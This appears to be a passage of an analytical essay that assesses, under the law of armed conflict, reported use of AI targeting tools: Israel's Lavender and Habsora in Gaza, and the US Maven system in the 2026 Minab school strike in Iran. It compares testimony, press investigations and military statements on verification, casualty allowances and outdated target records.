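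The records are most important as evidence of the casualty allowances. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The next day, an order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The leadership removed that cap two days later. On 5 November, the leadership required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat.

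Kingsley also found that identity checks varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a fighter only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war, the military reduced this to one, and one soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked with none. Senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came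 from an algorithm or a person, which would have made it hard for them to ask the right questions.

| | Abraham | Kingsley | NZ Herald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on a name from Lavender | For junior targets, only that the person was male | Varied by unit, from overheard admissions to none | One piece of human intelligence, sometimes none |
| Time for review | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No general figure | Three minutes to five hours |
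| Errors | About 10 per cent of names, from the army's sample | No rate, but six officers said databases were sometimes out of date | No rate for Lavender |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior fighter | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Up to 20, from a written order | About 15, from soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence |

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's investigation, think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong. The shortest review the Post reported was nine times as long as the twenty seconds B. described. But the Post's range of review times covers buildings recommended by Habsora as well as people identified by Lavender, and one of its sources said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male. Twenty seconds was probably not typical of all reviews, but B. could still have described his own work accurately.

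### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gave its fullest reply in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a page last updated on 19 October 2026. The IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that the systems select targets autonomously and that the military uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

According to the IDF, a human analyst always identifies the target, following a procedure that binds every intelligence officer. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Specialists from other fields contribute assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering operational, policy, humanitarian and legal factors. Officers must take feasible precautions and weigh the anticipated military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, using all reasonably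 available information. They must do this for each strike individually, never for a whole category of targets.

The IDF says it first used Habsora operationally in 2021. By its account, the tool merges large datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and the analyst must examine the basis for a suggestion before treating the object as a military objective. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says staff regularly update the database and verify its data. It also says the database isn't a list of people whom the military may attack, and that a person's inclusion can't be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. According to the IDF, both tools give analysts only information they could have found elsewhere, and reduce errors by making relevant information easier to find. The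 IDF says it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides its people and equipment among civilians.

In April 2024, The Guardian published a shorter reply from the military, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers allowed pilots to drop unguided bombs accurately.

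The military's claim in that reply that it did not use any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist is difficult to accept. Abraham obtained a recording and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of the military's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Some of the disagreement may be about wording. Sixteen of the soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley's team described databases, including Lavender, that held suspected fighters' phone numbers and addresses, and a database can also store a score.

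The IDF's page contradicts the officers on procedure but gives no review times, error rates or casualty limits to compare with the officers' figures.

### How far the accounts conflict

Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both sides may be telling the truth. The military may be describing how it designed the tools and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers may be describing what happened in the first weeks of the war, when a search tool became a means of approving targets. The New York Times found that practice varied between units, which supports this explanation.

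Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution, and that it was equally reasonable to conclude that Israel used technology to comply better with the law. His warning about sources is fair, since an anonymous officer may exaggerate or mistake his own unit's habits for policy. But the New York Times drew on written orders and far more witnesses than +972, and its findings support the claims of larger allowances and, for some units, of reliance on Lavender. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent have much less support.

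More testimony appeared in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor introduce their documentary of the same name, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Some of the interviews had already appeared in earlier articles, so not all 24 soldiers are new witnesses. The army rejected the soldiers' testimony, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026).

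One officer in the film says he cleared strikes on hundreds of homes knowing that families were inside, and that "the objective is to destroy". If that was the real aim of a strike, the strike was a deliberate attack on civilians, whether or not the commander's reliance on software was reasonable. Abraham and Szor believe that the killing of civilians was intentional and note that a UN commission has called the campaign genocide. Israel denies this and says that it follows international law. The NZ Herald reported that South Africa's genocide case at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions.

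In December 2024, a panel appointed by the Israeli military's chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. Prosecutors had by then charged nobody over the air campaign, and the only officers known to have lost their jobs were two who had overseen a drone strike on foreign aid workers.

### Applying the test to the officers' account

If the officers are right and the strikes were aimed at fighters, the army failed to verify its junior targets. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a fighter had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man, and the army bombed the new owner in his home. The schoolteacher in the imagined strike would have died in the same way. Other units waited until they heard a man talk about his role in Hamas, so a better check was feasible at least sometimes. An officer who could have made such a check but did not would have breached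 the duty to verify.

The known error rate of 10 per cent is not unlawful in itself. The staff drew their sample from names that Lavender had selected, so the result means that about 90 per cent of those names were correct. A 90 per cent chance that a man is a fighter would satisfy most of the standards that lawyers have proposed. But if the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been between about 7 and 14 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that is roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly identified as fighters.

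It is also unclear what counted as a correct result. Reviewers reportedly checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they trained it partly on data about employees of the Internal Security Ministry and used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. If the reviewers used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results. B. also said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets. The people this added were the ones most likely to be civilians, and the earlier sample may have included nobody like them.

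Twenty seconds would be enough to confirm a file that somebody else had already checked thoroughly, but the officers said nobody had. One of them argued that only a senior commander was worth an officer's time, and that in war one has to accept a margin of error for the rest. This is a sensible way to ration staff, but it reverses the legal reasoning. Haque, Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attacker needs more certainty when the target matters less, whereas the army reportedly required the least evidence for the least valuable targets.

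Whether the casualty allowance was lawful depends on how officers used it. An order that lets a mid-ranking officer risk 20 civilian deaths could be an ordinary casualty cutoff, and it would be lawful if that officer still weighed each strike and refused those in which the expected harm was excessive. But the officers told Abraham that the army applied the number to all suspected junior fighters without weighing each strike. A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". An approval given this way involves no proportionality assessment, even when only one civilian is likely to die.

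Peter Gersten, a US general who helped command the campaign against Islamic State, described American limits well below the allowance of 15 or 20. He said the cutoff for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. Hamas had just invaded Israel and was still firing rockets, which could justify a higher number for a man who is launching rockets. It is much harder to justify 15 deaths for someone whom one of the officers called a "garbage target".

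The law permits an attack on a fighter at home, even when he is asleep, but it requires the attacker to choose a feasible method that reduces civilian harm. The officers said the army chose homes because they made the target easier to find. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that more than nine in ten of the women and children killed in October 2023 died in residential buildings. It doesn't identify which strikes used Lavender, but it does indicate how much the choice of place affected civilian deaths. If soldiers could have attacked the same man on the road the next morning with a similar chance of success, they should have waited. If they had no other chance to attack him, they had to weigh the advantage of killing him against the deaths of everyone else in the house.

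A warning could also have reduced the harm, but it might have let the target escape. In 2014 the Israeli military gave the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, three chances to leave before it bombed his home. Everybody survived, including him. On 10 October 2023 it struck without warning while he was visiting his siblings, and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, his brother told the New York Times. The law requires effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and a commander could reasonably argue that the risk of escape meets that exception. If she gave no warning, she would have to count all the relatives in her assessment.

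A junior officer who followed these rules would have some defence, because his superiors had approved both the list and the allowance. But B. knew that phones often changed hands, and an officer who knew of that defect needed separate evidence about the man.

In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army used Lavender unlawfully in several respects, but this does not mean that every use of the software would be unlawful.

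### Applying the test to the military's account

The procedure that the IDF describes could make it reasonable for a commander to rely on the systems' output. Under that procedure, an analyst treats the output as a lead, a second officer approves the target, and a commander weighs each strike separately. But two details of the IDF's wording would allow weak verification.

An analyst using Habsora must examine a suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and must consult additional sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The analyst could therefore comply by rereading the data the system had already used, which would miss an error in the underlying intelligence. The ICRC's standard is stricter because it requires users to check an output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

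Under the rule for Lavender, analysts cannot identify someone as a target solely because the system lists them. Almost any additional fact would literally satisfy this rule, including that the person is male. The rule is valuable only if analysts must find evidence that distinguishes fighters from civilians. The military's standing procedure may well require this, but the requirement does not appear in the public description.

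The military says the tools make analysis more precise, which is plausible, since an analyst who can search all the records at once may find the fact that clears someone. But its account doesn't give an error rate, and a commander would need to know how often analysts using Lavender had been wrong, and in which kinds of cases. The account also doesn't specify a minimum time for review. A minimum is unnecessary if analysts can take as long as a file requires, but an open-ended duty to investigate offers less protection if their superiors expect a fixed number of targets each day, as five officers told the New York Times.

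If every commander really weighed every strike, as the rule on individual assessment requires, the strongest criticism of the casualty allowance would no longer apply. A limit of 20 would only determine who made the judgment, and investigators would have to examine the strikes one by one. They could still find that many were disproportionate or relied on poor phone-based estimates of how many people were at home. On strikes at home, the military maintains that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. If he is a member, soldiers may attack him, but they must still consider whether they could feasibly do so somewhere with fewer civilians.

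Even if this account of the rules is accurate, it would not clear Israel of responsibility for units that ignored them. Superiors who learned that some analysts were relying on Lavender alone would also have had a duty to stop them. The military says superiors would have overruled such analysts, but it has not published how often they did.

### Faults of the software and faults of the rules

Some of the reported mistakes came from the software or its data. Lavender confused fighters with relatives, police officers, and people who happened to share a fighter's name and nickname. Better data would have prevented some of these errors. People set the threshold and the casualty allowance, decided that a male voice was enough to approve a target, preferred to strike targets at home, and chose unguided bombs. Both people and software contributed to the problem with the training data, since developers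 decided to count civil defence workers as Hamas operatives and the software then applied that decision to the whole population.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the civilian deaths come from the decision to accept ten civilian deaths for one junior fighter, rather than from mistaken identification. A. gave the example of one fighter at home with ten civilians. Suppose that the army carries out 100 such strikes, that 10 per cent of the targets are really civilians, and that everyone in each house dies. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men identified by mistake. If Lavender made no mistakes and nothing else changed, 100 strikes would kill 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians. If the army instead cancelled the ten mistaken strikes and did not replace them, 900 civilians would die.

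B.'s account also supports this. He said that the allowance dropped to five for a time, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was in it. The software was the same as before, but the lower allowance stopped many of the strikes until the army raised it again.

Still, a rule that permits strikes on all junior fighters has little effect if nobody can find them. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track these men, and an officer had to go through a long process to approve killing even one person. Lavender made it possible to apply the new rule to tens of thousands of men. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

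Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI's main contribution was to let the army approve each strike separately while the total destruction grew to a scale that no single review considered. Daniel describes a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, as the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth later reported it. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

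The story only partly supports Ben Daniel's argument. It suggests that the need for approved targets was slowing the bombing, and that producing targets faster would remove this limit. But a government willing to bomb without a list of targets might have caused similar destruction without AI. No one can tell from the published evidence how many strikes the software added. Ben Daniel is right that reviewing strikes individually can miss the total harm, a concern Shereshevsky shares, but the existing proportionality rule applies to each attack separately.

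### Whether there was time for fuller checks

The officer who defended the margin of error said there was no time to investigate everyone. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Checking them for 30 minutes each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. The 300 soldiers in the target centre could have done it in about eight days if they had no other duties. That workload is heavy in the first week of a war but manageable over two months.

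The army also had to check only the people and buildings it was about to strike, not the whole list. By its own count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, an average of about 430 a day. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken about 214 hours of work a day, or 27 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Many of these targets were buildings or had come from the prewar bank, so the number of new names was smaller.

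The pace was faster at the start. Elliott calculates from the air force's statements that it struck about 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If an analyst spent half an hour checking each target, 18 analysts would have had to be at work at any moment, or 54 over three shifts. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were available at a time, so each would have had less than 17 minutes to review a target. Cox correctly objected that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, but this makes the analysts' checks more important.

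These calculations probably make the task look easier than it was. Half an hour is enough to read a file and compare dates, but may not be enough to find a separate source. Listening to calls requires Arabic speakers, and the target may not say anything useful. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents could alone take more than an hour. If each target took two hours on average, the 15,000 targets would have needed 107 analysts a day, about a third of the soldiers in the target centre. Some of the centre's soldiers would have lacked the necessary training.

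The military was partly responsible for its shortage of trained people. Before the war, its signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, had cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, according to the NZ Herald. The prime minister and the officers' superiors pressed for more targets. The military also faced real urgency. Hamas fighters were still inside Israel on 7 October, rockets were falling, and a senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership feared an invasion from Lebanon. These facts could excuse a hurried check on a rocket crew, but they do little to excuse one on a supposed junior fighter asleep at home several weeks later. The order of 5 November itself classed some low-ranking fighters as posing no imminent threat.

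Fuller checks may have been infeasible for some targets in the first days, and for some methods of checking, but that is not a general excuse. Where an analyst could find no other evidence about a man in the time available, the army could have left him alone and moved to the next name. C., another of Abraham's sources, said officers did move on when they had to call off a strike, because 36,000 other targets were waiting.

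### The records that would decide between the accounts

Interviews cannot establish how often analysts relied on Lavender alone. The military's own records could, if it kept them.

| Record from October to December 2023 | What it would contain if the officers are right | What it would contain if the military is right |
|---|---|---|
| Computer logs of each review | Many approvals within seconds, with the underlying intelligence unopened | Time spent on the underlying intelligence and, where relevant, on other sources |
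| Rejected names | Very few men rejected | Regular rejections, with reasons |
| The accuracy sample and Lavender's settings | A loose definition of a Hamas operative, and lower thresholds on days with few targets | No score at which a person became a target |
| Proportionality assessments | One casualty number for all junior fighters | Separate reasons for each strike |
| Decisions about place and weapon | Homes chosen by default | Other places and weapons considered |

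The share of names that analysts rejected would be especially informative. If about 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong, a very low rejection rate would mean that analysts had missed most of the mistakes, however long they spent on each file. Investigators would have to sort the records by unit and week, because a three-month average could hide a unit that checked nothing in October.

They would then need to compare a sample of approved names with evidence gathered after the strikes, such as family testimony, hospital records and Hamas's own lists of its members. Some of this evidence no longer exists because the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead.

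Further testimony may be harder to obtain. It is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* that Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers who appear in the film in October 2026. The military could publish review times and rejection rates as weekly totals without exposing its intelligence sources.

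## Iran: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the city of Minab on a school morning. The US military had made a mistake about a building that had its own website, whereas many of the disputed targets in Gaza were people, whose role in a war is hard to establish from a distance. Officials and reporters have since traced the mistake to records that were years out of date, but they disagree about how much AI contributed to it.

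### The attack and the dead

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once been part of the base. Air Force Times reported that, according to an analysis of satellite images, a wall separated the two by 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

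The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reconstructed the attack in a report that the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled for debate on 21 September. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the mission found that Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice between 10.30 and 11.30. The first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The strikes were so close together that both missiles were almost certainly in the air before the first one landed, so the last useful moment to stop the attack was before launch.

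The school was one of many aiming points. The mission counted seven detonations across the school and the base, and Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight. Amnesty International (2026) found that guided weapons struck 12 other structures in the compound.

The UN mission reported that the strike killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Airwars (2026), which rebuilt family trees to identify victims by name, had recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded by October. Iranian figures are higher and less consistent. State media reported 168 deaths according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but 168 children and 14 adults according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of these reports has probably confused the total with the number of children. Human Rights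 Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited Iranian authorities for a toll of at least 175 in March. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The first explanations for the strike blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. An official told The Intercept (2026) that another defence agency had given long-outdated coordinates to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

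A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave the fullest version of this explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. Former military officials said the compound would have come from a list that the US had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list and would have removed a known school. Reviewers would also have checked the target again in the day or two before the strike, but if they had no older images to compare with the current ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the entry. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images, or simply an internet search, could have revealed the school.

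The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. Nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

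The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the image can't fully explain the mistake. Preventing it also required someone to compare the image with an earlier one, recognise what had changed and correct the official record. The analyst in 2019 apparently did the first two.

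In July, two sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders had seen warnings in the databases that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had bypassed them for "expediency". Harici similarly reports that both MIDB and MARS indicated that information needed updating before use. If this is right, the commanders had notice of the problem, but CNN's sources are anonymous and do not reveal exactly what appeared beside the entry for this building.

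Bloomberg's investigation in September, which Калинин (2026) summarises in Russian in *Удар США по школе в Иране*, attributed a larger role to AI. It cited Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the unpublished internal review. The report agrees on the old imagery and the missed note. It adds that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by about 90 per cent, cuts that Crootof also blames. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself.

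These accounts are mostly compatible. An old entry remained because an analyst's correction had no effect, the people who might have caught the error had lost their jobs, and some of those who stayed thought the software would catch it. That belief is a form of automation bias. People could have created the error, as Semafor's sources say, and trust in AI could have helped it go uncorrected, as Bloomberg's sources say.

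### What remains unknown about Maven

The accounts conflict most on how the school became a target. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Maven had recommended the site. Albergotti's sources say the target was chosen from a standing list long before the war. Both could be true, because a program that draws on the official database can recommend a site already in it. Maven would then have repeated the old mistake and perhaps raised the site's priority, which is the danger Woodcock and Dorsey describe.

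In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) says that Maven helped US forces identify priority targets and choose weapons in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. This does not show that Maven did both for the strike on the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

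To establish Maven's role, an investigator would need to know:

- whether the system proposed the site, ranked it or only displayed it;
- which of the older records and public sources it could search;
- whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which Albergotti's sources say is common practice when reviewers notice an anomaly;
- whether it contributed to the casualty estimate or the choice of missile;
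- what the officers who approved the strike believed it had already checked.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike. This defence is fair if the military never asked the system to look for old records, but weaker if the company led users to expect such a check. The published accounts don't settle whether it did. Albergotti claims that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. A current model with internet access could very likely have found the school, but Maven was already in use, and nobody has reported that it gave any warning.

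### The UN mission's finding of a war crime

The mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos, photographs and evidence about the weapons. It rejected the suggestions that a missile had strayed from the naval base or that an attack on the base had damaged the school incidentally. It found that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact" (quoted by YAC News). The direct hits on the centre of the school support this, because two missiles are very unlikely to stray into the same building.

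This shows where the missiles were aimed, but not that anyone knew children were there. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that forces with such advanced technology could only have hit the school deliberately, Space War reported. But an accurate missile will also hit a school if whoever supplied the coordinates mistook the building for a military target.

According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the mission concluded that the US had acted recklessly rather than just carelessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified this. The school was clearly identifiable, and the mission found no evidence of military use.

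The mission named the war crime as launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It reached the same conclusion about a strike at Lamerd that day, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

Under Additional Protocol I, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so a strike may be indiscriminate even if the missile was aimed at one particular building. It's reasonable to say that an officer who knows a building may not be military, and has not found out whether it is, has not directed the attack at a military objective. If the officer did not know the building might not be military, the strike looks more like a mistake of fact. The argument that the strike was indiscriminate therefore depends mostly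 on the finding of recklessness.

The best public evidence that an officer knew of the risk is CNN's report of the bypassed warnings. How much the warnings prove depends on their content. A standard notice on thousands of records would alert an officer less than a flag on this particular record, but even a standard notice would have identified a specific defect that a new photograph could reveal. The mission's conclusion rests on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than criminal conviction requires, and it concerns the conduct of the US as a state. The mission's published conclusions do not establish which officer knew of the risk.

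The US can also be responsible without any finding of recklessness. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International concluded by mid-March that the reported use of old intelligence pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions. Such a failure would breach the duty to verify even if nobody committed a war crime.

### The American response

President Trump first suggested that Iran might have hit its own school, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In June he said "nobody" had attacked it on purpose. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike. But he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

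The White House dismissed the UN report and said only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report's findings no credibility and noted that the US had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither response, as reported by Associated Press, addressed the evidence about the school. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could later use its material.

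The Pentagon's investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. An official told Cohen that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By early July the military had not ordered the third stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources called this omission unprecedented for a strike of such importance, while the official said the special investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Not ordering that review delayed lessons that might have helped commanders who were still approving strikes.

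### Why the casualty estimate could not catch the mistake

The Pentagon has not published its casualty estimate for the school, but the method US staff use could have produced one close to zero. Analysts count civilians in and around a target according to what each building is for. If the file lists a school as a naval building, they count the people inside as military personnel or leave them out.

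Suppose planners intend to hit 13 neighbouring buildings in the morning. One is a school that normally holds 200 people at that hour, and no other civilian buildings are nearby. The table compares what happens under each entry for the school.

| | Listed as a naval building | Listed as a school |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at it | Allowed | Forbidden, unless it has become a military objective |
| Civilians assumed inside | 0 | 200 |
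| Casualty estimate for the building next door | "Low", so the analysis stops | Further analysis if the school lies within the weapon's radius |
| Likely changes to the plan | None | A smaller weapon, or an attack when the school is empty |

The wrong entry makes the school a target and also removes the children from the casualty estimates for strikes on the buildings around it. Better blast models would not help, because they would calculate the effects of the explosion correctly and still count no civilians. A casualty cutoff would not help either, because a strike with no expected civilian deaths is below every cutoff.

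The commander would then see a military advantage and no civilians at risk, so she could approve the strike in good faith without weighing one against the other. In the imagined strike on the house, the screen at least showed three civilians, which gave her a reason to think about the people inside.

An estimate of zero also treats the record as certain. If *q* is the chance that a building listed as military is now in civilian use, and *N* is the number of civilians whom the strike would then kill, the expected number of deaths is

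*qN*.

With a 2 per cent chance of error and 150 people inside, the result is 3, the same as for the house. *N* might be close to zero for a remote radar station, even if the record is old, but a small doubt can matter a great deal for a large building on the edge of a town. These percentages are invented, and a force would have to audit its database to find the real ones. The calculation can help staff decide which old records to check first, but it can't replace verification.

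### What the commander should have asked

US analysts must warn the commander when imagery is more than 90 days old, and imagery from seven years ago is far past that limit. A reasonable commander should therefore have asked when someone last photographed the building, whether anyone had compared that picture with an earlier one, and what evidence showed that the enemy still used the building. A recent review date would not have answered these questions, because staff reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without changing its entry.

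She should also have asked what the intelligence about the Iranian commander established. A report that he was somewhere on the base might explain why striking the site seemed urgent, but it would not identify the building he was in or update the old record of the school.

A commander has good reason to rely partly on a central database. She cannot investigate every building in a foreign country, and a list that analysts and lawyers have maintained for years ought to be better than one she could assemble herself. The workload before the war was also heavy. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the possible target lists in the preceding weeks. An officer who received a file marked as current, with no warning or sign of civilian use, might have been reasonable to trust it.

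The case is much weaker for the senior commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings. A database is useful for finding possible targets, but information marked as needing an update does not support final approval until somebody has updated it. The US has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

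A new check was practicable even for the opening day's targets. If staff needed 15 minutes to compare old and new images of each of 1,000 fixed targets, the work would take 250 hours, or about eight working days for four analysts. They could begin with occupied buildings and old imagery, and leave doubtful sites off the first day's list. Some buildings would need a longer investigation, and commanders might have feared that a delay would let Iranian forces disperse. But the US and Israel chose when to attack, so they could have finished checking a building that had stood beside the base for years before they began the strikes.

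Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. This is a persuasive judgment of the command, but a junior officer's responsibility would still depend on what was in the file and what power she had to stop the strike.

### Central Command's use of AI to check old intelligence

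After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising a later Bloomberg report, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public sources and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before approval.

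These changes support the view that using AI can be a precaution, because the new checks can stop strikes but are not used to propose them. If the checks work, a commander relying on an old target file would find it hard to justify ignoring them.

The changes are also some evidence of what was feasible in February, but an organisation may improve its methods after an accident without having been negligent before it. The upgraded software may have needed months of work, but comparing two images or searching for a school's website did not.

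In a hypothetical example, a program checks a database of 10,000 buildings listed as military, of which 50 are now in civilian use. It flags 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, producing 45 correct warnings and about 500 false ones. At half an hour per building, analysts would need roughly 270 hours to investigate all the warnings, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole database.

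Fewer than one in ten of these warnings is correct, which is acceptable for a list of records to check, though it would be alarming for a list of people to attack. A false alarm takes only half an hour of an analyst's time and may delay a strike. The force should therefore set the program to warn on fairly weak evidence, provided it has enough analysts to investigate.

The five civilian buildings that the program misses are the main danger. Their files would show no warning, and officers might take this as proof that the records were sound, much as some staff reportedly did before Minab. The screen should show which sources the program searched and how recent they were. "No school found in images from this month" is more useful to a commander than "no anomaly", which could mean that the program had nothing new to examine.

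Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one day's target list, the old entry will remain in the official database until somebody changes it there. An analyst spotted the school in 2019, but the discovery failed to protect anyone because it stayed in a separate tool. A commander who relies on the new checks needs to know that someone is responsible for entering each correction in the official record, and that her own staff will look at the building again before launch.
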